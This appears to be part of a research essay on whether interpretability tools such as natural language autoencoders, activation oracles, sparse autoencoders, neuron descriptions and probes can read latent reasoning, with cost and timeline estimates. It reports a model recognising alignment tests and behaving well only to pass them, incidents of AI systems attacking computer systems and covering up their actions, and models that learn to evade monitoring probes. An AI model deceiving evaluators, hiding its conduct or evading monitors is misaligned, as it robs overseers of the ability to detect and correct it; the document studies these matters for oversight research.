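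### Do the descriptions help to predict a model?

One way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict what the model will do. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built such a test from unexpected behaviour in ordinary use. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function that returns random numbers. It did so in 26 of 30 responses when the inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

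AI agents read each conversation and estimated whether a proposed edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle (which answers questions about activations). None of these tools improved predictions for either of the main models tested. Changing the agent, its instructions and the number of activations it could inspect made no difference. Several of the researchers had helped develop NLAs or activation oracles, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

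The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never connected them. Among edits that did change the behaviour, only 0.6% had an NLA description that explicitly said one caused the other. An activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt, so the test may require information that isn't there. But following a chain of reasoning also requires knowing how one step leads to another, and a list of the topics in each activation doesn't show that.

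Bazzani and Mossing got a more encouraging result when they asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. The NLA evidently brought out information that the model held but couldn't report when asked. However, the questions were about lasting properties of a text rather than steps in an argument.

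### Asking an activation a question

An activation oracle takes activations and a question, such as "What is the model's goal?", and writes an answer. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) found that oracles could recover facts and harmful tendencies that researchers had trained into a model, even when these didn't appear in the text. The oracles had not been trained on activations from a model modified in this way.

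Oracles learn partly from questions whose answers researchers already know, such as what a system prompt told the model to do. Much of the rest of their training is identifying words before or after the chosen position. This makes them good at reconstructing nearby text, so an oracle can answer many questions about a model's thinking by inferring what the model has just read.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a forum post about tests on Qwen3 models, describes several attempts to rule this out. In one, the researchers took identical short phrases, such as "No, because it's a", from responses to pairs of maths problems. One problem in each pair lacked necessary information, so an oracle that read the activations should have answered differently for the two. The oracle gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing.

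The test closest to latent reasoning used arithmetic problems that Qwen had to answer without writing any working. When the researchers asked the oracle to predict the result, it repeatedly gave 10 and 12, even when the right answer was −8369. The oracle was better at detecting when researchers had slightly pushed the model towards talking like a pirate, and it did so before another model could detect the change from the text.

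Some of these faults may be fixable. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes better training conversations and using activations from several layers and positions. But further training can also introduce new faults. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words.

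An auditor's question can also hint at its answer. If the auditor asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can guess that the answer is probably yes. An NLA gets no such hint, which is one reason Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to its unprompted descriptions.

### An oracle for continuous thoughts

The blog post *Latent reasoning oracles research notes* describes an attempt to train an oracle on the continuous thoughts of a CODI model based on Llama-3.2-1B. The hard part was finding training examples, because writing questions and answers about a thought requires knowing what the thought means, which the oracle is supposed to reveal.

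The oracle trained on tasks whose answers could be obtained without reading the thought: predicting the final answer early, predicting how removing a step would affect that answer, and guessing the original question from the thoughts and the answer. Its descriptions were "mostly coherent but wrong". When asked what the model was thinking about, it might reply "72", the final answer to the problem rather than the step in progress.

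The author thinks the oracle learned little beyond the final answer because all three training tasks involved it. This informal experiment on one small model shows more about those tasks than about what an oracle could learn. Logit lens studies have found intermediate results in CODI's thoughts, so an oracle trained differently might report them. The author next suggested training a model to write text that leads to the same hidden state as the thought. An NLA does something similar, and its main training stage doesn't need labelled examples.

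### What carries over to latent reasoning

Looped models look like the easier case because they still write ordinary text, so researchers could make warm-start summaries as before. But each position has a separate hidden state for every pass through the loop, which adds a difficulty. Bazzani and Mossing gave a verbaliser activations from 28 layers at once, and it detected concepts planted in an early layer more reliably than a verbaliser that saw only one layer. A similar design could take in several passes. However, their reconstructor only had to recover a single layer, so training did not require the descriptions to cover the others.

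Continuous thoughts create a problem at the start of training, during the warm start, which uses summaries of the text before each activation. In Coconut, the same text comes before the first thought and the sixth, because the model writes nothing in between. Training on those summaries would teach the verbaliser to describe every thought the same way. Researchers could use steps from written solutions instead, but that would bias the NLA towards describing those steps from the start, and whether the thoughts follow them is one of the things the NLA should help to find out.

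An existing NLA may not transfer either. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that an NLA can keep working on lightly fine-tuned versions of its original model, with noticeably worse reconstruction only for the largest model they tried. But teaching a model to feed its hidden states back in changes it much more than light fine-tuning does.

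The rules of thumb for spotting invented details would also be less useful. There is no written reasoning to check a description against. A detail that repeats at neighbouring positions is also weaker evidence that the detail is true, because an intermediate result may appear in just one thought, as 40 did in the crossword and sudoku problem.

Describing a series of states together hasn't yet solved this. Bazzani and Mossing gave some verbalisers twelve consecutive activations from ordinary text. The descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from that text, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. Copying can help the reconstructor without telling a reader anything new. Bazzani and Mossing also tried averaging activations over many positions, so that long transcripts would take less computation to read. This helped reveal that a model had made something up, because signs of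 the invention were spread over the whole passage. But it made a secret word harder to find, because the word was much clearer at one position than elsewhere. Averaging over a chain of thoughts could blur the intermediate results in the same way.

Some thoughts may have no ready wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this possibility even for ordinary models, where a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be detectable in the activations but impossible for the model to describe. Much of what an ordinary model's activations contain helps to predict words, though, whereas a continuous thought serves to produce a useful next thought. If a developer trained a model that reasons in continuous thoughts only on whether its answers were correct, those thoughts would be less likely to match anything a verbaliser had learned to describe.

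A developer could instead train for readability from the start, as *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* does. Its model decodes its thoughts into text without seeing the original question, so the thoughts have to contain the information it needs. This prevents the decoder from solving the problem again, but the training requires written solutions, and readability that a developer has trained for is no longer independent evidence.

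A better test for an NLA would adapt the DiffusionGemma experiment, in which researchers forced the model's hidden vectors through a short list of words. At every step of a latent chain, researchers could turn the hidden vector into text, have an unrelated model paraphrase it, turn the paraphrase back into a vector and let the reasoning continue from there. If the model still solved its problems, its reasoning would have passed through ordinary language, much as written reasoning does. The paraphrase would make it harder for the verbaliser and reconstructor to rely on a private code. Denamganaï found little sign of such a code in the NLA he tested, since paraphrasing its descriptions barely affected reconstruction. But changing a single fact in a description also barely affected reconstruction, so current NLAs would probably lose the numbers that a chain of arithmetic depends on.

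## How well has interpretability kept pace with new models so far?

Interpretability researchers now study new models much sooner than they used to, but they still read only parts of what those models compute. The first detailed account of how a language model performs a task came more than four years after the first GPT. In 2026, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. This record is the best guide to whether tools for reading latent reasoning will arrive before it is in wide use, as the bet requires. But almost all of the record concerns ordinary transformers, and several tools that did well on small models disappointed the people who tried to use them.

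### From image models to Claude, 2020 to 2024

The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, traces its work back to a series of articles published from March 2020 to April 2021. In them, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others mapped circuits in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. A circuit is a group of connected neurons that together do one job. One circuit detected cars by combining detectors for windows and wheels. Other neurons made no obvious sense, and the most famous of these responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

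Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The popular explanation became superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons, so every neuron takes part in many unrelated concepts. Anthropic demonstrated the effect in 2022 in toy networks built for the purpose. That November, *Interpretability in the Wild* explained how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The researchers found 26 attention heads that are mainly responsible for these completions, and confirmed this by intervening on the model. This explained a hidden computation, but only for one grammatical pattern in a model that was almost four years old.

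If superposition was the obstacle, a tool that separated the combinations might remove it. In October 2023, Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. An SAE rewrites an activation h as a sum of learned directions:

    h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each direction d is a feature, each a is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the error and the total activity, so nearly all the a's are zero at any moment. Anthropic extracted more than 4,000 features, many of them easy to recognise, from the 512 neurons. When it announced *Towards Monosemanticity*, the company said that for the first time it saw engineering, not science, as the next main obstacle to interpreting large models.

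The engineering went quickly. In May 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model released less than three months earlier. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that when researchers boosted the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude mentioned the bridge in its answers no matter how irrelevant it was.

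The move from a toy model to a commercial one took seven months, the fastest advance on record in this field. But Anthropic also estimated that finding all of Claude's features this way would take far more computation than training Claude had. Even a complete list of active features would only be a start on reading a chain of latent reasoning, because it would show which concepts are present but not how one led to another.

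### Trying to use the features

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published an update titled *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The team had tried to detect harmful requests, and a simple probe on the raw activations did better than probes that used features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), especially on kinds of prompts missing from the training data.

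The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAEs, because a probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect and an SAE doesn't, and reading latent reasoning partly means noticing things nobody has labelled. But Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes another complaint, that different teams mapped the same model and got different features. A feature that researchers had taken to mean "God" might also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to unrelated text.

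That same month, Anthropic went beyond lists of features with attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another on a particular prompt. The method has three steps:

1. Train a more readable stand-in for the model's feed-forward layers, made of features.
2. Run a prompt and record how strongly each active feature pushes on later ones and on the output.
3. Suppress or add features in the original model to check that the graph is right.

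The researchers applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku about five months after its release. In their best-known result, Claude had to rhyme with "grab it" and picked "rabbit" before it began the second line, then wrote towards it. TIME reports that the researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

This work came closer to reading latent reasoning than any earlier work on a commercial model. The researchers found steps the model had not written out, worked out their order and tested them. But they reported that the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that a person needed hours to work through a prompt of a few dozen words. Researchers can choose their examples from the successful quarter, but a monitor has to deal with whatever the model is doing, and nobody knows whether the method would work on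 a harmful plan.

By the end of 2025, some leading researchers had concluded that full understanding of models was the wrong goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained that the DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, using experiments to measure its progress.

Nanda and colleagues recount their favourite example, which came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its usual alignment tests and found no misalignment. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misalignment rose to roughly 8%.

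In this case, researchers got an answer in time using a very simple interpretability tool. But they already suspected what was wrong and could build a vector for it, so they didn't have to read what Sonnet was thinking. The episode is good evidence that researchers can answer narrow questions about a new model quickly, but little evidence that they can do the same for open-ended ones.

In January 2026, Barez complained in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* that methods for explaining models still rarely led anyone to act on the explanations.

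### Back to neurons in 2026

Meanwhile, some researchers had begun to suspect that neurons were less messy than commonly thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that feed-forward neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as SAE features do, and used these neurons to trace circuits without training an SAE.

The idea reached a much wider audience on 15 October 2026 through the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who wrote it and now works at the company Goodfire, was one of the people who originally made the case for superposition. He argues that he and others misread the evidence. When he looked again at the cat-and-car neuron, he saw that it detects V shapes. He says other neurons look mixed because they grow offshoots during training. One that detected "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do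 it yourself", which no longer contains "iy".

Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In his 2023 project at OpenAI, on a different model, just 1.7% of neurons were judged interpretable.

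The 1.7% and 90% figures don't measure the same thing, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything*, so the difference between them doesn't show how much progress has been made. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, but a different definition of "one meaning" could change the figure much more. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose and finds several of the examples still polysemantic. He doesn't regard the essay as a significant update to the big picture.

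Two papers in November replaced some of the judgement with tests. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on the strongest 7.8%. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison.

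In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could repair. They acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron contributes, not just at what activates it. Each neuron always adds the same vector to the hidden state, scaled by how active it is:

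    contribution = activation × fixed output vector

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it helps the model output "John", so its effect is consistent even though its inputs look unrelated. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases, and that a neuron's output meant roughly the same thing across most layers.

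### What the neuron results offer for hidden reasoning

Neuron descriptions may be most useful for looped models. A looped layer uses the same weights on every pass, so each of its neurons adds the same vector every time, and a description written for one pass might work for all of them. With SAEs, researchers might need a new dictionary for each pass. This is untested, and later layers could still use the same vector differently from one pass to another.

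Looped models may also be harder to read. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable, but neurons in the smaller versions covered coarser concepts. One neuron might stand for cars in general, where a larger network has separate neurons for many kinds of car. A looped model has fewer stored neurons than an ordinary model that performs as well. If the same pattern holds, each of its neurons should cover a broader concept, so a description of the neuron should be less informative about what it is doing on any particular pass.

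But a continuous thought is a whole hidden state, the sum of what many neurons and attention heads have added. Understanding every neuron doesn't by itself reveal which of them produced a given sum. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects the field to need separate tools for feed-forward layers, attention and the running total that passes between layers. He considers only the feed-forward layers fairly tractable so far, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

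Tools for reading the running total are improving too. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a successor to the logit lens, estimates how small changes in an intermediate activation affect what the model later produces. It averages this over many positions and uses the average to translate activations into words, but some positions are very noisy and distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sorted activations into clusters, fitted a translation to each and gave little weight to the bad ones. Their version revealed the intermediate values in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier lenses did. This is the most direct progress from 2026 on reading unwritten steps, though again in ordinary models.

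Nanda also doubts that describing each neuron would cover everything that matters. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, or about 47 billion possible pairs. Almost all of these pairs are surely irrelevant, but descriptions of individual neurons don't show which ones matter. Cammarata would presumably reply that every neuron someone explains limits what its neighbours could be doing, so the whole network may be easier to understand than a chosen part. That is plausible once nearly all of a network has been explained, which nobody has done yet.

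Neurons have so far been useful for safety work, but not dramatically better than the alternatives. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons picked by a Claude agent or a simple similarity search generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE features showed much the same weakness in DeepMind's tests. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, without the extra training that an SAE or a probe needs.

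### Forecasts and what came of them

Anthropic's 2023 view that engineering was the only obstacle was partly right. Scaling sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to a commercial model took months, but scientific problems followed. Researchers disagreed about what the features meant and whether they were the right units, and three years later researchers were debating neurons again.

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the company a more specific goal of having interpretability reliably detect most model problems by 2027. His prediction was separate from that goal. He bet on a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, so between 2030 and 2035, and worried that extremely powerful AI might come first, perhaps in 2026 or 2027.

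As of December 2026, nothing Anthropic has published comes close to the goal. In the company's auditing game, an AI agent with an NLA usually failed to uncover a single planted secret, even though the conditions favoured the NLA. A tool that reliably detects most problems should do better than that, though Anthropic may have better tools than those it has described.

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand how models work, but now favours research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that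 of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Another reason is a series of incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up what they had done. Lindsey describes a growing need to investigate the causes of such behaviour, which often means working out what the model was thinking when it acted. These investigations are valuable, but they take place after the incident.

Anthropic's change came a year after DeepMind's. These two leading teams have not necessarily given up on full understanding, since a team can also put it off because its partial tools have become useful enough to be in demand. The reason makes little difference to anyone betting on a complete reading of hidden reasoning, because either way the people best placed to produce one have put other work first.

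Individual experts have been just as hard to rely on. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a hopeful essay about Cammarata's findings, recalls that he once left the field pessimistic about its future, and that Olah wondered whether much of a neural network might be unobservable "dark matter". Cammarata now thinks interpretability may be far more tractable than people assumed, possibly in the near term. Well-informed people have been wrong, or at least changed their minds, in both directions within a few years. This is a reason to doubt both confident pessimism about the tools and any plan that depends on them arriving on schedule.

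### How long new designs go unread

The most relevant measure for the bet is how long a new kind of model exists before someone reads part of its hidden computation and confirms the reading with an intervention. GPT-style models appeared in 2018. Researchers ran partial causal tests of gender bias in them in 2020, before the circuit study of 2022. Large diffusion language models, the family that includes DiffusionGemma, arrived in early 2025 with LLaDA. Looping is much older. 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, the Chinese edition of Raschka's article on Astra, begins its account with the Universal Transformer of 2018, but the first sizable looped language model that researchers tried to read was Huginn, from 2025.

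| Kind of model | Appeared | Causally tested reading | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style transformers | 2018 | Circuit for one sentence pattern, 2022 | About four years |
| Continuous thoughts | Late 2024 | Intermediate results in CODI on three-step arithmetic, by 2026 | One to two years |
| Diffusion language models | Early 2025 | DiffusionGemma working through a short list of words, 2026 | One to two years |
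| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Mid-2025 | Maze route located in one of two states, 2026 | About a year |
| Looped language models | 2018; Huginn in 2025 | None in the lens studies of Huginn | Still open |

These dates are rough, and finding an earlier experiment could shorten any of the lags. Still, the trend is encouraging. Much of the improvement comes from researchers starting with existing tools, such as the logit lens and activation patching, which the people studying GPT-2 had to develop as they went.

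But the achievements in the third column are small. Reading three steps of arithmetic is much less than monitoring an agent at work, and a maze route that nobody can break into parts barely counts as a reading. The rest can take a long time. Researchers still can't fully explain what a GPT-style transformer is computing, eight years after these models appeared and four years after that first circuit.

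The models with short lags are also ones that anyone can download or that their developers chose to study themselves. Outsiders can't start studying Astra's internals because OpenAI hasn't released its weights.

### Will AI researchers close the gap?

Optimists have reason to expect faster progress over the next few years than over the last few, because AI agents now do much of the work. In the Goodfire study, agents ran experiments on a neuron, proposed a description and tested it. If the obstacle is the number of neurons, more computing power can supply more of this labour.

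Some evidence comes from alignment research more widely. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce known faults such as deception and sycophancy. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried to improve its scores on safety benchmarks. The agents' best methods did better than those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours for the same task. Starting the agents off with the humans' ideas didn't help.

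Sceptics answer that the same agents also design new models. Mowshowitz's *AI #193* quotes a warning in Anthropic's filing for a public share sale that the company may imminently meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Some of that faster progress would be in model architectures.

A little arithmetic shows what the two sides are disagreeing about. Suppose a new design takes L years to read well enough, and developers move on to another design every T years. The newest design is then readable for this share of the time:

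    readable share = 1 − L/T    (or 0, if L is larger than T)

If interpretability tools take one year to catch up with a new design and a new design arrives every two years, the tools cover the newest design half the time. If a new design arrives every year, they never cover the newest one. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, the lag and the time between designs both shrink tenfold, so the share of time covered stays the same. Optimists therefore need to show that interpretability is speeding up more than the design of new models.

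The benchmark study is less reassuring on that question than its headline result suggests. The agents had a score to improve, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose their task partly for that reason. They contrast it with problems that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows but doesn't say. On such problems, an automated researcher's mistakes can get past the people checking its work. Reading latent reasoning is largely a problem of this sort. An agent can test whether a description predicts when a neuron fires, but it has no comparable score for whether an account of a long hidden plan is right. Researchers could create one by planting secrets in models for agents to find, but the agents might then get good at finding only the kinds of secrets people plant.

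Architecture research doesn't have this difficulty, because researchers can measure whether a new design lowers the prediction error. But it is slowed by the need to eventually train the design at full scale, which is expensive and takes months, while thousands of agents can study a finished model in parallel. I don't expect this to help interpretability much, since developers can try many designs on small models first, but it does mean sceptics can't assume that interpretability will fail to keep up.

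New models also aren't necessarily harder to interpret. InceptionV1's last layer was once the standard example of an uninterpretable layer. Cammarata reports that with later architectural improvements, and no change in the network's size or training data, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret. Engineers made those improvements to help deep layers learn, and the gain in interpretability was accidental. Another change could just as easily reverse it, and latent reasoning designs differ from ordinary transformers in the feature that makes text a useful record of reasoning.

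The lag depends partly on when people start. Ouro and Nanbeige4.2-3B have open weights, so agents could work on looped models now, before larger ones spread. For continuous thoughts, researchers have only small models and lightly adapted larger ones to study, and their findings may not hold for a model trained at length to reason with continuous thoughts.

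## What would it cost to read every hidden step?

Even a good tool that is ready in time can't replace written reasoning if nobody can afford to run it. Describing hidden reasoning in sentences currently takes far more computation than writing the reasoning out would have taken. Other tools need much less computation. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI already use one kind, the probe, to screen what their models do, but a probe detects only what someone has trained it to detect.

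### Building the tools and keeping them current

Training a tool for a small or medium-sized model is fairly cheap. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for a language model took about 24 hours on a single A100 chip. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn an activation into text and back, cost more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the main training stage for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. That is 576 chip-hours, or about $1,700 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour.

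Such tools usually read a single layer, so covering a whole model multiplies the cost, which also grows with the size of the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that training an NLA may be prohibitively expensive for frontier models, although Anthropic did train one for Claude Opus 4.6.

The work must be repeated for each new model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares four published collections of SAEs, two for Gemma models and one each for Llama and Qwen. Training and fine-tuning also change a model's weights. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that training a new verbaliser, the half of an NLA that writes the descriptions, for every fine-tuned copy would cost more than the audit.

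The researchers therefore applied existing verbalisers, unchanged, to models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions. If positions were independent, an auditor who read the descriptions at 20 of them would find the word about 95% of the time, even at the lower rate. This is encouraging, but the secret was unusually easy to find because the models had learned to keep hinting at it.

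Some of this reuse may also be a bad sign. Denamganaï cites tests in which one model's reconstructor could use descriptions written by another model's verbaliser, but lost roughly 20% to 60% of the gains from reinforcement learning. In the same tests, the NLAs mostly summarised their input. A summary of the input transfers easily between models because it contains little about how either model is thinking.

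### Storing the hidden states

An auditor who wants to read hidden steps afterwards needs a record of them. According to *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, a token of text takes 2 bytes to store, while its activation at one layer takes about 8,000 bytes, or 4,096 times as much. For *Gemma Scope* (2024), a similar collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, storing the activations from 8 billion tokens at one point in the 9-billion-parameter model took about 100 tebibytes. Doing this at every point in that model and a smaller one took about 17,000 tebibytes. Even so, the researchers calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once.

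Those are training sets, and a monitor needs much less. For a model that reasons in continuous thoughts, a developer only has to save the text and the thoughts, because feeding them back into the model recomputes the other activations in one parallel pass. If each thought is a vector of 8,192 sixteen-bit numbers, a million thoughts take up about 16 gigabytes, which costs well under a dollar a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Storage is therefore unlikely to make reading every step unaffordable.

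### How much a vector can hold

The size of these vectors can exaggerate how much information hidden reasoning contains. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 words carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. A vector of 8,192 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits, nearly 8,000 times as much.

This is an upper bound. To reach it, the model would have to set every bit independently and respond differently to every combination. In practice, many of the numbers vary together, and tiny changes to a vector rarely affect what the model does next. Much of the remaining information is about the prompt, which the monitor already has.

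The amount a model uses is therefore far smaller, but nobody knows by how much. Google DeepMind's test of DiffusionGemma kept only tokens with a probability above 3%. This left at most 33 tokens at each position, which were enough for the benchmarks. There is no comparable measurement for a large model trained to reason in continuous thoughts. An NLA's description doesn't provide one either, because its 500 or so tokens, which carry at most about 8,500 bits, leave out part of the activation that may matter.

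### Running the tools

The cost of reading one hidden state varies enormously between tools. The table compares it with the computation the model needs to write one token:

| Tool | Cost of one reading, in tokens |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on all layers | About 1/140,000 |
| SAE with 65,536 features, at one layer | About 1/30 |
| Logit lens | Less than 1 |
| NLA | About 500 |

The probe figure is based on *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which calculates that a probe on Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. The model itself needs about 54 billion, or two for each parameter. The SAE figure is for Qwen3-8B, where finding the active features in one layer takes about 0.5 billion operations, compared with 16 billion for running the model. Reading all 36 layers this way would take slightly more computation than running the model.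 The logit lens repeats a multiplication that an ordinary model already does whenever it writes a token.

Reading every continuous thought with a probe or the logit lens is therefore affordable now, but someone still has to interpret the probe's score or the lens's list of words. The NLA is expensive because it uses a copy of the model it describes to write sentences. Using it to read every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens, or $50 at an assumed price of $10 per million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to run NLAs on every token of a production reinforcement learning run, but think SAEs or probes might scale to that.

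### A break-even example

The following calculation is an illustration with made-up numbers. Suppose one latent step replaces k written tokens and costs about as much as writing one token, so it saves k − 1 tokens. Explaining a step costs the equivalent of r tokens, and the monitor explains a fraction f of the steps. The explanations use up the whole saving when f × r = k − 1, or

    f = (k − 1) / r

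If k is 10 and r is 100, then f = 9/100, so explaining more than 9% of the steps would make latent reasoning use more compute than writing the reasoning out. With an NLA, r is closer to 500, and the limit falls to 1.8%.

A more realistic k may be lower still. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's experiments, models that wrote out their reasoning used about 25 to 28 more tokens on arithmetic than models that answered directly. Six latent thoughts replaced that text, so k was between 4 and 5. On one set of logic puzzles, k was about 14 or 15, but the models barely needed their latent thoughts there. With k = 4.5 and r = 500, the break-even point is 0.7%, or about one thought in 140.

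The calculation leaves out the compute used by a second model that reads the results. Suppose this monitor uses as much compute to read a token as the original model uses to write one. Written reasoning then takes the compute of 2k tokens per latent step replaced, and latent reasoning takes 1 + 2fr. The two are equal when f = (2k − 1)/(2r), which is 9.5% for the first example, so including the monitor makes little difference.

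Cheaper chips wouldn't change the result, because they would cut the cost of writing out reasoning and of explaining hidden steps by the same proportion. Shorter descriptions or a smaller model to read the steps would help, if they still captured the reasoning. The break-even point only marks where the saving in computation runs out, so a developer might accept the extra cost if the latent model were faster or more capable.

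Looped models need a separate calculation because they still write out their reasoning and are usually looped to save memory. Explaining one state from each of four passes would take about 2,000 tokens for every token the model writes.

### Checking the output

A description of a hidden step can be wrong, so some compute has to go to checking it. The best check is to change a hidden state and see what happens, but the model then has to rerun every later step. Testing each of n latent steps once takes about n²/2 further steps. A chain of six steps needs 15, while a chain of 1,000 needs about 500,000, or 500 times as many as the original reasoning. Researchers can do this for a few short problems, but a monitor could do it only for a few suspicious steps.

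Human attention may run out before computing power does. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report on the company's monitoring, false alarms prevent OpenAI from keeping round-the-clock alerts on for all its workloads. Only alerts from frontier training runs can wake someone at night, and alerts for internal traffic from its coding agent, Codex, are switched off. To illustrate, a tool that described 10 million thoughts a day and falsely flagged one description in 10,000 would raise 1,000 false alarms daily.

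### What a probe can and can't find

Full reading is so expensive that developers screen with probes first. The simplest kind multiplies each number in a hidden state h by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total to a probability:

    probability = σ(w · h + b)

The weights w and the constant b come from labelled examples, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the model has already computed h, the probe adds almost no computation.

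Cunningham and colleagues use such a probe to protect Claude from people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's earlier defence, two separate classifier models, had increased computation by 23%. In the newer system, a probe checks every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a classifier built on a small Claude model. The probe passed on about 5.5% of real traffic over a month, and the whole system used 3.5% as much computation as the earlier one. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

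Google DeepMind got similar savings when screening for requests to help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) matched the accuracy of a full language model with probes that cost over 10,000 times less. Adding a language model for the uncertain cases gave better results than that model achieved alone, at about a fiftieth of its cost. The savings were smaller in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), where combining probes with a language model typically gave equal performance at a half to a third of the cost.

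These are good results for detecting misuse, where developers know in advance what to look for. But as *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* points out, neither Anthropic's system nor Google's deals with misaligned models, including models that learn to evade a probe during reinforcement learning.

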